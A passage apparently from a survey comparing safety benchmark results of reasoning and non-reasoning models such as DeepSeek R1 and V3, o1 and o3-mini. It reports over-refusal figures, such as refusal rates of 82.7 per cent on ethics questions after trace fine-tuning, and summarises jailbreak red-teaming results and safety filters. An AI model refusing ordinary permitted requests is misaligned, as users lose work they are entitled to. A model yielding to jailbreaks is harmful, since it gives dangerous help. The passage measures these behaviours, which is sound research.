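| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | – | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
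| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | – | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

V3 and R1 share a developer and a base model, so they are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. R1 is far better at mathematics and gave more unsafe answers to the plain questions, by more than four standard errors. Under jailbreaks, the gap is almost 50 points. But the two models were trained differently after the base model, including on safety, so the gap may not come from reasoning.

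R1 and o1 solve almost the same share of AIME24 problems, yet their rates of unsafe answers under jailbreaks differ by 74 points. Reasoning ability evidently does not determine how safe a model is. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the models themselves, because o1's figure includes the effect of any filters OpenAI runs. With DeepSeek's filter switched on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreaks than o1 did.

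A low rate of unsafe answers can come from very different behaviour. On the plain questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were about equally safe, but o1 rejected half of the questions and Claude hardly any. The rejection columns do not measure over-refusal, since the questions are risky and a refusal may be the right reply.

HarmBench scores can depend on whether the judged response includes the model's reasoning. Without the filter, V3 had a safety score of 67 per cent and R1 had 35. R1's score rose to 58 when DeepSeek hid the reasoning from the judge, so most of the gap came from the reasoning. DeepSeek adds that R1 did badly on copyright, for example by writing out song lyrics on request. DeepSeek also replaced the benchmark's usual judge with GPT-4o, so these scores are not comparable with HarmBench figures from other studies.

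### What outsiders found

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and with OpenAI's o3-mini. R1-70B is Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on R1's answers. The first four rows give the percentage of safe responses to harmful tasks, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered in full.

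| Test | Items | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks) | 377 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 80.9 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 500 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 95.4 |
| Spear phishing | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 250 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 92.8 |

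R1 was clearly safer than V3 on AIR-Bench but clearly less safe on two of the cybersecurity tests. R1-70B was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, which fits the laboratory finding that imitating reasoning traces weakens refusals. o3-mini was by far the safest. It also refused slightly more harmless requests, but 250 prompts are too few to rank models that differ by two or three points.

Capability can also make each harmful answer worse. V3 and R1 attempted phishing in every conversation, so their harmful-response rates on that test are identical. But Llama 3.3, acting as grader while also being one of the models under test, scored V3's skill at manipulation at 2.17 out of 5 and R1's at 2.89. A constraint on the share of harmful answers would treat the two models alike, while a constraint on graded severity would distinguish them.

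R1 did worse in jailbreak tests. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 jailbreak prompts researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried on R1 worked, compared with 26 per cent for o1-preview. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) found that a later version, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

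Some of these comparisons are between a model alone and a service with added safeguards. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, but a policy filter rejected 44.8 per cent of the test inputs for o3-mini, apparently before they reached the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3 and called this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. On that reading, R1 shows the effect of too little safety training but provides little evidence of how much capability a model would lose through more of it.

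### Correlations across many models

Comparing many models should average out the peculiarities of any one of them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models that predate today's reasoning models. They combined the results of twelve capability tests into one score, the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component), which accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between this score and the results of a range of safety tests. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score higher on safety.

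| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising wrongdoing) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found by gradients (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The high positive figures mostly reflect what the tests contain, since a model needs knowledge to recognise wrongdoing or a misconception. Ren and colleagues therefore warn that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. The strong negative figure for biological weapons also results from the scoring, which counts correct answers against the model.

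The jailbreak tests come closest to measuring the harmful-response rate, and the more capable models were somewhat less safe on them. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation would need to be about 0.39 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the TAP result reaches this threshold. However, many of the models belong to the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller.

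Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a negative correlation between reasoning and safety, but more recent models can show the opposite pattern. In the seven models they used, before they applied any safety training, the Spearman correlation between reasoning accuracy and the harmful-response rate was −0.82, so the better reasoners tended to be safer. Size is probably the reason, since the larger Qwen3 models were both more accurate and safer.

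Neither a positive nor a negative correlation shows what would happen to one model if its developer trained it further. Suppose developer A has two models with capability scores of 40 and 50 and harmful-response rates of 30 and 34 per cent. Developer B spends more on safety, and its models score 60 and 70 with rates of 8 and 12 per cent. At both companies, the model that scores ten points higher on capability has a harmful-response rate four percentage points higher. Yet across all four models, the correlation between capability and harm is −0.8, so capability appears to reduce harm. The NIST comparison has this structure, since the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and the American models also resisted jailbreaks better.

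### Comparing models with their counterparts

Comparing each reasoning model with a similar ordinary one removes some of these differences. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does this for open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In its main chart, accuracy on MATH500 rises from 49.8 to 70.8 per cent, while a safety score falls from 80 to 20 per cent and five other measures of trustworthiness also get worse.

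However, the chart combines models trained in different ways. The safety score comes from distilled models (trained on a stronger model's reasoning), the stereotyping score from models trained with GRPO, and the other four from models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The averages for each kind of training are less uniform. All figures are percentages, and the prompts are neutral or harmless except in the last row.

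| Measure | Ordinary | Fine-tuned on traces | GRPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private data leaked despite examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |

Distillation greatly improved privacy, although the chart shows the opposite. Fine-tuning on traces did the most damage overall, but GRPO did worse on stereotypes, so neither method preserves every aspect of alignment. On ethics questions, over-refusal explains much of the apparent loss of judgement in the models fine-tuned on traces. Their reported accuracy of 25.7 per cent and refusal rate of 82.7 per cent add up to more than 100 per cent, so the accuracy cannot simply be the share of all questions answered correctly.

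Kini and colleagues attribute the damage to drift, which they measure by KL divergence from the ordinary model. The model fine-tuned on traces had drifted furthest, which fits this explanation. But on neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled and GRPO models had similar divergences (357 and 346), although distillation barely raised average toxicity and GRPO raised it by almost 14 points. The pairs are also imperfect because, as the SafeReAct study noted, the R1-Distill models did not start from aligned models.

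*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) avoids the pairing problem by varying how long the same model reasons. Between no reasoning and the longest setting, the paper's measure of alignment failure, ALR, rose from 7.3 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but only from 3.1 to 5.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Each model's weights are the same at every setting, so differences in safety training cannot explain the rise. But the measure compares clean and altered inputs, so the result concerns robustness to prompt changes more than willingness to answer harmful requests.

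### Limits applied outside training

DeepSeek's filter enforces safety without changing R1's weights. It checks each request against a keyword list and, if the conversation is flagged, uses V3 to determine whether to withdraw the answer. On the plain questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 points but raised rejections by 21.7 points, so the share of safe, informative answers fell by 5 points. It does not affect R1's mathematical ability. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without the filter.

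DeepSeek publishes its reward, but other developers rarely disclose the objective they optimise, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safety of a model such as o1 comes from a formal constraint, hand-set weights, better data or a filter.

A developer can also apply a limit when it decides whether to release a model, much like the acceptance test in HC-RLHF. The limit could cover failures that a harmful-response rate does not measure, such as taking actions without permission.
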